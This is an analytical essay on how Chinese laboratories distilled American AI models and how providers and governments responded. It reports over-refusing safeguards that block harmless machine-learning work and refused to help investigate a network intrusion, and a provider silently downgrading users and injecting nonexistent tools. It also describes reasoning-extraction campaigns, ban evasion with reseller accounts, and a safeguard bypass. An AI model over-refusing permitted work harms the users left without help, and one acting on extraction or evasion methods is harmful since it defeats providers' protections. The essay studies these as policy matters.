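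The July traffic matters more for DeepSeek's later models. Under Lambert's assumption, it would total 120 to 300 billion tokens, which is no longer a small experiment. The claim that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's strategy is therefore more plausible for the second half of 2026 than for when DeepSeek first caught up.

### Coding agents, reasoning and general knowledge

Distillation has probably helped most with coding agents. Moonshot and MiniMax aimed many of their requests at this skill, and in February Lambert thought that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at it. The companies kept finding new ways to reach Claude after Anthropic banned their accounts, so they evidently thought its answers were worth the trouble. Those answers may have given them only a head start, because they could have reached the same level later with unit tests and reinforcement learning, or distillation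 may explain most of their recent catch-up in coding agents. The American official's view could be right here, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

American models probably contribute less to Chinese progress in mathematical and scientific reasoning. A Chinese laboratory developed strong reasoning in R1-Zero without using a teacher model's solutions. Distillation takes much less computing power to add reasoning to a small model, but since January 2025 the teacher could be R1, a Chinese model that is free to download. Claude and GPT may still save a company computing power on harder problems. For the leading Chinese models, the saving could reasonably be anywhere from almost nothing to substantial, and there is little evidence that they could not have learned to reason without American models.

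General knowledge probably depends least on distillation. The Shanghai team's student model got no better at factual questions after training on o1's answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on tests that require a lot of recall, even though OpenAI can distil them from its own larger models with full access. A Chinese company can collect facts from Gemini only more or less one at a time, and can get them far more cheaply from web pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores far below Gemini on short factual questions, as one would expect if distillation had transferred little of this knowledge.

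## How American companies limit copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot take back answers that a customer has already saved, so their defences have to work before then. They restrict who can open an account, hide the most useful part of the output, look for suspicious requests, and make repeated attempts to copy slow and expensive.

### Who can open an account

The lists of supported countries and Anthropic's ownership rule work only if the provider knows who the customer is, and a reseller can hide that by using a false identity. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't supply it. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government identity document before they could use its most advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation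 every 90 days, so a network of 20,000 separately verified accounts, the size of the largest one Anthropic described in February, would need 20,000 documents in that time.

Identity checks raise a reseller's costs but also turn away some honest customers, who may not want to send a passport to an AI company. They help less when someone has stolen a real customer's credentials.

### What the API returns

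Providers now give paying customers less information about how their models produce answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers once returned the probabilities their models assigned to each token, but have since restricted them because of the risk of copying. OpenAI returns only summaries of its models' reasoning, as Anthropic has done since Claude 4, and Google's API returns summaries of Gemini's thinking.

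Hiding the reasoning completely is difficult, because a model working on a long task needs to refer back to it. Anthropic's API sends the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check the company introduced to stop distillers from tampering with these conversations. The API checks whether the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the reasoning. If they aren't, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to continue without that reasoning.

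On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone, including customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Several of the newest models also accept reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue saved conversations after a ban.

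Encryption doesn't protect a model's reasoning against every attack, so a provider also has to make the model itself resist manipulation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that went back to at least the first week of July. The operators targeted the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

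Hiding a model's reasoning does not protect its final answers. A developer can have Claude grade letters, write a test or repair a training script and use the result without seeing how Claude arrived at it, so a provider has to detect these uses to limit them.

### How providers notice copying

One way to limit copying is to screen each request with a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts requests into allowed and suspect. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers when it released Fable 5 in June. It sent requests flagged as distillation to the less capable Opus 4.8 and told the user, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, now lists one category for attempts to extract reasoning and another for requests that could help someone develop a competing model. The second category could cover grading and engineering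 help as well as the collection of training examples.

OpenAI combines safeguards of this kind with training that makes its models harder to exploit. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI tests these models against six AI models that play the attacker. The defending model, such as one from the GPT-6.2 series, has to distinguish ordinary questions from attempts to extract its reasoning.

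Many requests look harmless individually, but a thousand accounts with related payment details that send similar requests on the same schedule are probably linked. Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to one organisation and ban them as a group. OpenAI does the same and has closed between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked increase in summer 2026. TechInformed reports that Google has disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

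Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts by October, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许. The speed of the bans matters more than their number, because resellers replace closed accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that rate, an account would send about 70 exchanges in two hours. If Anthropic had closed every account that quickly, Alibaba would have needed about 42,000 new ones a day to maintain its peak volume.

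### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic says that its classifier for reasoning extraction mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, a false-positive rate close to that of its safeguards against biological weapons. If customers sent 100 million legitimate requests a day (an assumed figure), a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would block 100,000 of them.

The number of real attempts determines whether most blocked requests deserved it. If distillers send N requests, the classifier catches a share c of them, and there are L legitimate requests, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

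cN / (cN + 0.001 × L).

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of distillers' requests. If they send 1.6 million a day, Alibaba's average from May to July, the classifier correctly blocks 1.44 million. It also blocks the 100,000 honest requests it mistakes for distillation, so 94% of its blocks are correct. If most distillers give up and the total falls to 16,000 a day, it correctly blocks 14,400 but still makes 100,000 mistakes, so only 13% of its blocks are correct. A classifier that drives distillers away can therefore end up blocking mostly honest customers, even though it blocks no more of their requests than before.

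The 0.1% rate is an upper limit. At a tenth of that rate, there would be 10,000 mistakes a day, and 59% of the blocks in the second example would be correct.

The risk also builds up over a long job. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, a coding agent that sends 300 requests would have a 26% chance of at least one mistaken block. In practice, the risk probably depends on the type of work. Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models, so a researcher who trains small models may be blocked regularly, while a payroll programmer may never be.

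### Making repeated attempts expensive

Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also resumed charging for some blocked requests, even when Claude has written nothing. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which include reasoning extraction and help with competing models. Blocked requests also count towards the customer's ordinary rate limit.

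The charges for blocked requests are small. At $5 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 20,000 tokens costs 10 cents. Before these changes, one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to find out which would reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on those that worked. At 10 cents each, the requests in that search would have cost about $1,200, compared with the millions of dollars that a large campaign might cost at API prices. Tighter limits probably hinder distillers more, because even those with money to spend have to wait or find new accounts.

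### What Anthropic's 90% to 99% measures

On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

This is a large reduction in the most valuable kind of output. A distiller taking a billion reasoning tokens a day could gather 20 billion, the amount the Olmo 3 team used for supervised fine-tuning, in 20 days. That would take 200 days after a 90% cut and about five and a half years after a 99% cut, by which time the model it was copying would be badly out of date.

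The figure doesn't cover final answers or summaries, which are still useful for training. It also doesn't show how much worse any Chinese model became. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction would be smaller if the remaining distillers are the hardest to detect. The new defences also had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat them. The result shows that Anthropic could stop most of what distillers were doing in the late summer of 2026, when the distillers had had only weeks to adapt.

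### Costs to honest customers and to the provider

Some legitimate software edits earlier parts of a conversation, usually to shorten it or change the model's tools. Developers must rewrite such software to work with preserved thinking. Until they do, they can let the API drop the affected reasoning, but they may then pay for many more output tokens from Claude. Developers who leave conversations unchanged benefit slightly, because the API can reuse more of its earlier processing, which is cheaper and faster.

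A developer may also trigger the reasoning classifier by asking Claude to write out its thinking before answering, as many people did with older models just to get better answers. The API can automatically retry most other kinds of blocked requests on another model, but Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this kind, so the developer has to change the prompt.

Fable 5 caused more anger because Anthropic at first limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected that no clear line separates such development from other AI research, including safety work, and that Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often blocked harmless requests. A researcher who gets a poor answer and doesn't know why may abandon a good idea. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the release, Anthropic agreed to make the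 downgrades visible and give API users a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction, citing national security and its ban on building competitors.

Safeguards also made it harder for outside testers to measure Fable 5's performance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a comparison in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. Safeguards had sent some of Fable 5's tasks to Opus 4.8, and the pass rate on those was 17.6%. The published score therefore combines the results of two models, and it could change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. A foreign laboratory comparing its own model with Fable 5 would have the same difficulty.

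Anthropic says it has also lost "meaningful revenue" by turning distillers away. It says the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers pay for what they use. A company under pressure to show growth could be tempted not to check its largest customers closely.

### Altered sampling and watermarks

Researchers are also working on text that serves an ordinary reader but is bad training material. One method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher picks its words. Software uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a model trained on it. It then replaces the teacher's probability T(v) with one proportional to

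T(v) × e^(λ × h(v)),

where h(v) is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength. With λ at zero, nothing changes. Suppose the teacher would choose between two wordings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λ × h is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The new probabilities are 36% and 64%, so the teacher now usually writes the wording that is worse for the student.

On school-level maths problems, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also lowered the teacher's by about 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept. Other methods rewrite the reasoning after the teacher has finished, or retrain the teacher so that its text is harder to learn from. Anthropic has tried a related approach. Leaked source code for Claude Code showed that the API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions, presumably to spoil copied transcripts.

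A watermark makes copying easier to prove, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Unwatermarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A text with 580 is five standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance. If a student model trained on enough watermarked text learns the same preference, the teacher model's owner can test for it. That would be stronger evidence of copying than a model identifying itself as Claude, though the watermarked text could still have reached the student indirectly.

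Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say how well such defences work without saying who is attacking. Most published tests assume someone who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A real distiller may have more money and more skill, so they propose stating three things about the attacker:

- how many requests it can make
- how many different questions it has to ask
- what the API lets it send and receive

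They then retested antidistillation sampling with the same models and questions as its inventors, changing only the number of requests and one feature of the API, and reached the opposite conclusion about whether the defence worked. They warn that the original result could give false assurance to a court or legislator who relies on it. Their argument also applies to Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99%, because Anthropic measured it against the distillers who were attacking at the time.

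### Copying moves to another model

When one model becomes harder to copy, copiers can switch to others. Zhipu's employees gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable and turned to the company's older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

A provider's own figures can be misleading when a company switches to another provider's model. Suppose a Chinese company collects 100 units of reasoning from Claude, and Anthropic's defences cut that to 5. If the company then gets 60 units from another provider's model, its total has fallen by 35%, although Anthropic correctly reports a reduction of 95%. The defence still hinders the company, which has to use its second-choice model and rebuild its collection software.

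Companies that already use several American models can switch faster. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across many providers and have software that automatically switches routes when one is blocked. Anthropic cited this problem as a reason for publishing its methods, and urged other developers and the platforms that host models to adopt their own defences.

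### What competitors may tell each other

Each provider sees only part of a campaign. In the Zhipu case, Anthropic saw Claude being used to grade answers from a rival's model, evidence of copying that the rival might have missed. Anthropic says it shares information about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

American antitrust law allows competitors to share much of their information about cyber threats. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to be a problem. Technical details such as the internet addresses used in an attack reveal little about a company's prices or plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat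 information for cybersecurity purposes. The act was written to expire after ten years, in September 2025, and Congress at first extended it only for short periods, so companies can't treat the exemption as permanent.

It is also unclear how much distillation the act covers. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. Using stolen credentials would probably qualify as a threat, but opening an account honestly and then training a competing model on the answers might not. In that case, providers that shared the customer's details would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

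Agreeing on how to use the information is riskier than sharing it. OpenAI can tell Anthropic and Google which addresses a campaign used, and each can decide alone whether to ban the accounts. If the three agreed never to serve a particular company, that company could accuse them of a boycott. Agreeing to hide the same amount of reasoning, or to charge the same for blocked requests, would also limit competition on things customers care about. Even separate decisions can do serious harm if the warning behind them is wrong, because a start-up mistaken for a distiller could lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini within days.

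## How governments have restricted access

Anthropic can ban a Chinese laboratory's accounts. The US government can go further by freezing the laboratory's money and forbidding American companies to deal with it, and it has threatened penalties for distillation since April 2026. In June it took its most drastic step of the year, for reasons other than distillation, when it ordered Anthropic to keep two models with strong hacking abilities away from foreigners. The order relied on export rules designed mainly for things that people can ship or download.

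### Why using Claude from abroad was not an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technology, which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and also when it reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a deemed export.

Export controls are hard to apply to a hosted model. When an engineer in Seoul asks Claude to repair a program, the request goes to a server that may be in Virginia, and the repaired code comes back while the model's weights stay on the server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". An answer could itself contain controlled information, such as how to make a missile part, but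 a grade for a business letter would not.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, long took a similar view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting foreign customers use software remotely was not an export if they received neither the source code nor the underlying technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June.

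The Biden administration tried to control weights instead. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. At six operations per weight per token, a model using a trillion weights per token would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The rule exempted open-weight models and did not cover use through an API. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

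| What the foreigner gets | Position in US export law before June 2026 | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| An advanced chip | Licence needed for China, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | No |
| The weights of a closed model | Licence rule on paper, not enforced | No |
| The weights of an open model | No licence needed once published | No |
| Use of a hosted model | Generally not an export | The access, but not the answers |

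The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI work helped to modernise China's army. Americans need a licence to supply a listed company with anything the export rules cover. But if remote use is not an export, the listing did not prohibit Anthropic from letting Zhipu use its models. Anthropic's own terms prohibited this, and Zhipu used false accounts to get around them.

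A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have that power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

### Suing or prosecuting a copier

Contract law fits the conduct best, because the providers' terms expressly forbid training a competing model. But it is hard to find someone to sue. A reseller may have accepted the terms under a false name, while the laboratory that used the model's answers never agreed to them. Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, and Anthropic's cap on damages would keep any award small.

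Copyright law might even undermine a contract claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge dismissed X's original claims against a company that had copied its users' posts. He reasoned that X could not use its terms of service to control the copying of material whose copyright belonged to others. A distiller could make the same argument about answers that the provider has signed over to its customers.

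Copyright gives the providers very little protection. American copyright law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and Claude's answers usually don't have one. Copyright also protects wording rather than methods, and a distiller mainly wants the student model to learn the method. A company that sued for infringement would weaken its own defence against the authors who are suing it.

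Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and someone obtains it by improper means. Claude's hidden reasoning might qualify, but its ordinary answers go to every paying customer. Anthropic could reply that the collection of answers as a whole is secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Under federal law, however, reverse engineering is not an improper means, and a distiller would claim to be reverse engineering.

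The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use a system does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A Korean company that opened an account honestly and used the model's answers to train a rival has therefore probably not committed computer fraud, but someone who used stolen credentials may well have. According to Just Security, this law may fit the Chinese campaigns better than trade-secret law does, but indictments against people in China would probably be hard to enforce.

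In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms. This would remove much of the doubt about whether such distillation is illegal. But it would also let each company change what counts as a crime by rewriting its terms, and under the current terms the law could apply to a friendly country's national project as well as to a Chinese laboratory using stolen cards.

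### The order of 12 June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to a small group of partners because the model was so good at finding security holes. One partner was a South Korean telecommunications company, whose access worried the Trump administration. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic withdrew the company's access.

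On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release. The following week Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a possible way around those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. From 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

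The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in every country, and it considers it new to treat a model, or access to one, as an export.

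The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so knowing a customer's location would not have been enough to comply. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. If a firm in Chicago had 500 Claude users and 20 of them held work visas, Anthropic would have had to block those 20. It had no quick way to check users' status, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

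Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that the same bypass worked on models that had been on sale for months. That weakens the case for urgency, though a bypass matters more on a model that is better at hacking. Loveless, an export lawyer, gives the best defence of the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This defence better justifies a short suspension than shutting out Anthropic's own engineers, whom the company could have identified and supervised.

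### How the models came back

A second letter, on 26 June, let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence. It covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not apply to Fable 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). DW reports that, in exchange for the removal of the controls, Anthropic had promised to actively look for security problems and deal with them, among other things.

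Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had meanwhile asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the statute. Because the department withdrew the controls so quickly, the court may never have to decide whether using a hosted model is an export. The department could then make that claim again, and companies would have no ruling to rely on.

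OpenAI accepted a similar limit at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

### Objections from Congress

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what analysis his department had done beforehand and how it distinguished Anthropic's models from others. The second question was fair, since OpenAI also had a model with strong hacking abilities.

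Five Democratic senators followed on 3 August with a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger and that it needed to be able to act quickly. But they objected to secret, case-by-case decisions, and asked for written criteria and a way for companies to appeal. They argued mainly that customers who cannot predict when they will lose access to an American model will avoid building it into important work, and that some will choose a Chinese model instead.

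The senators gave two pieces of evidence, neither of them strong. First, the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, presumably Zhipu, roughly doubled after the order. Investors evidently expected the laboratory to gain, but this doesn't show that any customer switched. Second, after OpenAI's models broke into a company's network during a test in July, the company used a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help. This was a loss for American providers, but the models' safeguards caused the refusals, and the export order had ended weeks earlier. Excessive safeguards could drive customers away even without another export order.

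### Licensing without a published rule

Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a new model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order would work as a licensing system anyway, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

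The administration reportedly completed its framework for testing new models in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most outside the United States. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers, then reversed the request, and the British had no published rule to appeal to.

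The pressure can fairly be called "licensing", though it lacks much of a formal licensing system, such as an application form and a deadline. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such loose powers to favour one company over another. It would keep the power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to disclosure and court review.

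### Measures aimed at distillation

The June order did little to stop distillation, which was not its purpose. It covered Fable and Mythos, but Moonshot and Zhipu were mainly using Opus models, which remained on sale. The White House had addressed copying separately in NSTM-4, a memorandum Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April.

In NSTM-4 the administration promised to tell American companies about the tactics and people behind foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, and work with them on better defences. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable, but imposed none. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific penalties and a policy on the link between distillation and chips. A laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects, so restricting its chips would also limit its use of those answers.

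The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act goes further. Members of the House introduced it on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how it would work:

1. Within 180 days, the government would identify the companies that had extracted abilities from American models and the networks that supplied their fraudulent accounts.
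2. It would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add each company, and some of its majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List.
4. The president could freeze the company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it.

The reports to Congress could be more useful than the penalties because they would have to describe distillation's role in each laboratory's development, which no outsider has been able to establish. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have proposed their own sanctions.

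The last two steps in the House bill would have very different effects. An Entity List entry mainly cuts off chips and other controlled goods. Listed Chinese companies have evaded it by setting up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, according to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon. A sanctions order that blocks a company's property also forbids Americans to provide the company with services, so it would apply whether or not an answer from Claude counts as an export.

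Such an order would also be harder on Americans. Start-ups that have built products on Qwen or Kimi would need to know whether they could still pay Alibaba or Moonshot for hosting or a licence. Just Security therefore recommends starting with the Entity List and reserving full sanctions for laboratories that do not stop. It also suggests targeting the resellers early, which seems sensible because several laboratories can depend on the same network and few legitimate businesses would suffer.

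### Talks with Beijing and the threat of countermeasures

The day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal message to Beijing. The Next Web noted that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, which gave both sides a reason to treat distillation as part of a larger negotiation.

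A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memorandum as the start of "a new round of technology controls", driven by American unease about Chinese open-weight models. At the Chengdu meetings in July, the two governments at least narrowed their dispute to what counts as theft. They could agree, for example, to treat the use of stolen credentials and false identities as crimes in both countries, without first settling who owns a model's answers.

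If China's commerce ministry carries out its threat of countermeasures, it will have little business to take away from OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not sell their models in China. Just Security expects China to restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has before. The United States lacks significant capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a dispute about Claude could hurt manufacturers that have no connection to AI.

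Just Security argues that letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions gives Washington leverage, because he can offer to hold back if the laboratories stop. That discretion also lets him trade the sanctions away for something unrelated. To deal with new subsidiaries, one rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

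### China's own controls

China restricts foreign models as well. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require certain services offered to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Beijing laboratory that uses Claude internally to grade its model's answers does not appear to break them.

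Passing customers' requests to Claude is riskier because China's data laws limit the transfer of personal and other sensitive data abroad. The requests that Moonshot forwarded included surveillance records from Chengdu. Chinese regulators might therefore have their own reasons to act against this practice, which is part of what Anthropic complains about.

China also controls exports of its own technology. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms and some AI interface technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. These controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing model weights.

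### Should governments treat access like chips?

The best argument for controlling access is that American models can do dangerous things that foreign ones cannot. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 from July. On 41 exercises in exploiting software flaws, the most capable closed models ran code of their own choosing about 20 times, while Kimi never did. On a simulated company network, the strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts, and Kimi completed it in one. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which makes the comparison more relevant to the June order, since that order was based on the fear that someone would get around such safeguards.

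Access is also easier to withdraw than chips, because a provider can end it in seconds, whereas a chip keeps working after the rules change. In its guidance of 31 May, the Commerce Department repeated that Chinese-owned companies abroad need a licence for advanced chips, but let them keep using those they already had. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) concluded that American firms might have been selling these companies such chips for over a year.

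If the US government has trouble tracking chips, it will have more trouble tracking accounts. Someone smuggling chips has to buy expensive hardware and move it across a border, while someone reselling account access needs only another identity and a payment card. The companies that Anthropic accuses were already breaking its ban on Chinese customers, and making that ban law would not help Anthropic recognise them. It would mainly add penalties, which could deter resellers in countries willing to cooperate with the United States.

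Providers could also be penalized, because American export law allows civil fines even when a company did not know it was breaking the rules. A provider deceived by a false passport might be fined, so it would have good reason to demand documents from everyone and turn away customers it was unsure about. That could shut out a small laboratory in Nairobi more effectively than Alibaba, which can afford many more attempts to gain access.

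The harm to allies depends on how a government writes the rule. Baker McKenzie explains that the chip rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A similar rule for models would apply to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore but not to the Seoul laboratory, whereas the June order treated both alike. Even a well-aimed rule would come too late to restrict abilities that a Chinese laboratory had already copied and released as open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that after such a release, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

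Restoring allies' trust will be harder than fixing the rule. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy for the June shutdown, and recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access. Allied governments had no protection like the one the US government gave its own forces a week before the shutdown. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, a memorandum that Trump signed in early June forbids suppliers to disable AI systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves.

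Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method. Once officials identify the technical abilities that worry them, BIS could list those abilities in its holding category for newly controlled technologies. It might, for example, require a licence for any model that, with its safeguards off, can run its own code in more than a quarter of the 41 exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic could test for that before release, and foreign customers would have some warning that access might end. The threshold would need regular revision, because requiring a licence would do little good once a model that anyone can download passes the same test.

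## What losing access would do to domestic AI development

The June order lasted 18 days and covered two models, so no foreign developer had to do without American AI for long. A lasting cutoff would be harder on developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all closed the Seoul laboratory's accounts for good, the laboratory would still have its chips, its engineers, its own model and every answer it had saved. How much it slowed down would depend on how much of its progress had come from GPT and Claude, and on what it could use instead.

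### Replacing each use

Losing access would do the least harm to a laboratory's ability to compare its models with others. From published scores and tests against a strong open-weight model, it could still learn nearly everything except what only the newest American models can do. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the frontier.

Training data is harder to replace. A laboratory can still train on saved answers, but answers collected from Claude a year ago reflect what Claude could do then. Once the laboratory's own model reaches that level, training on them improves it little. The questions stay useful for longer because the laboratory can collect new answers to them from another model.

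The laboratory could use its own best model as that teacher, but this would take much more computing. Suppose Claude solves a hard problem in 70% of attempts and the laboratory's model in 5%. Two attempts by Claude give a 91% chance of at least one correct solution, and the laboratory's model needs 45 attempts for about the same chance. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the laboratory would have to generate 450,000 tokens on its own chips instead of buying 20,000. A developer can pay for an API as it goes, as Lambert notes in Interconnects, while a large cluster takes a big financial commitment.

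An open-weight teacher such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would solve more of the problems. One advantage over Claude is that open-weight reasoning models normally show their full reasoning. But running such a model is expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. At Moonshot's July price for K3 of $15 per million output tokens, $128 would buy 8.5 million tokens. A laboratory that needs fewer tokens than that per hour would spend less by using Moonshot's API, and it could start the same day.

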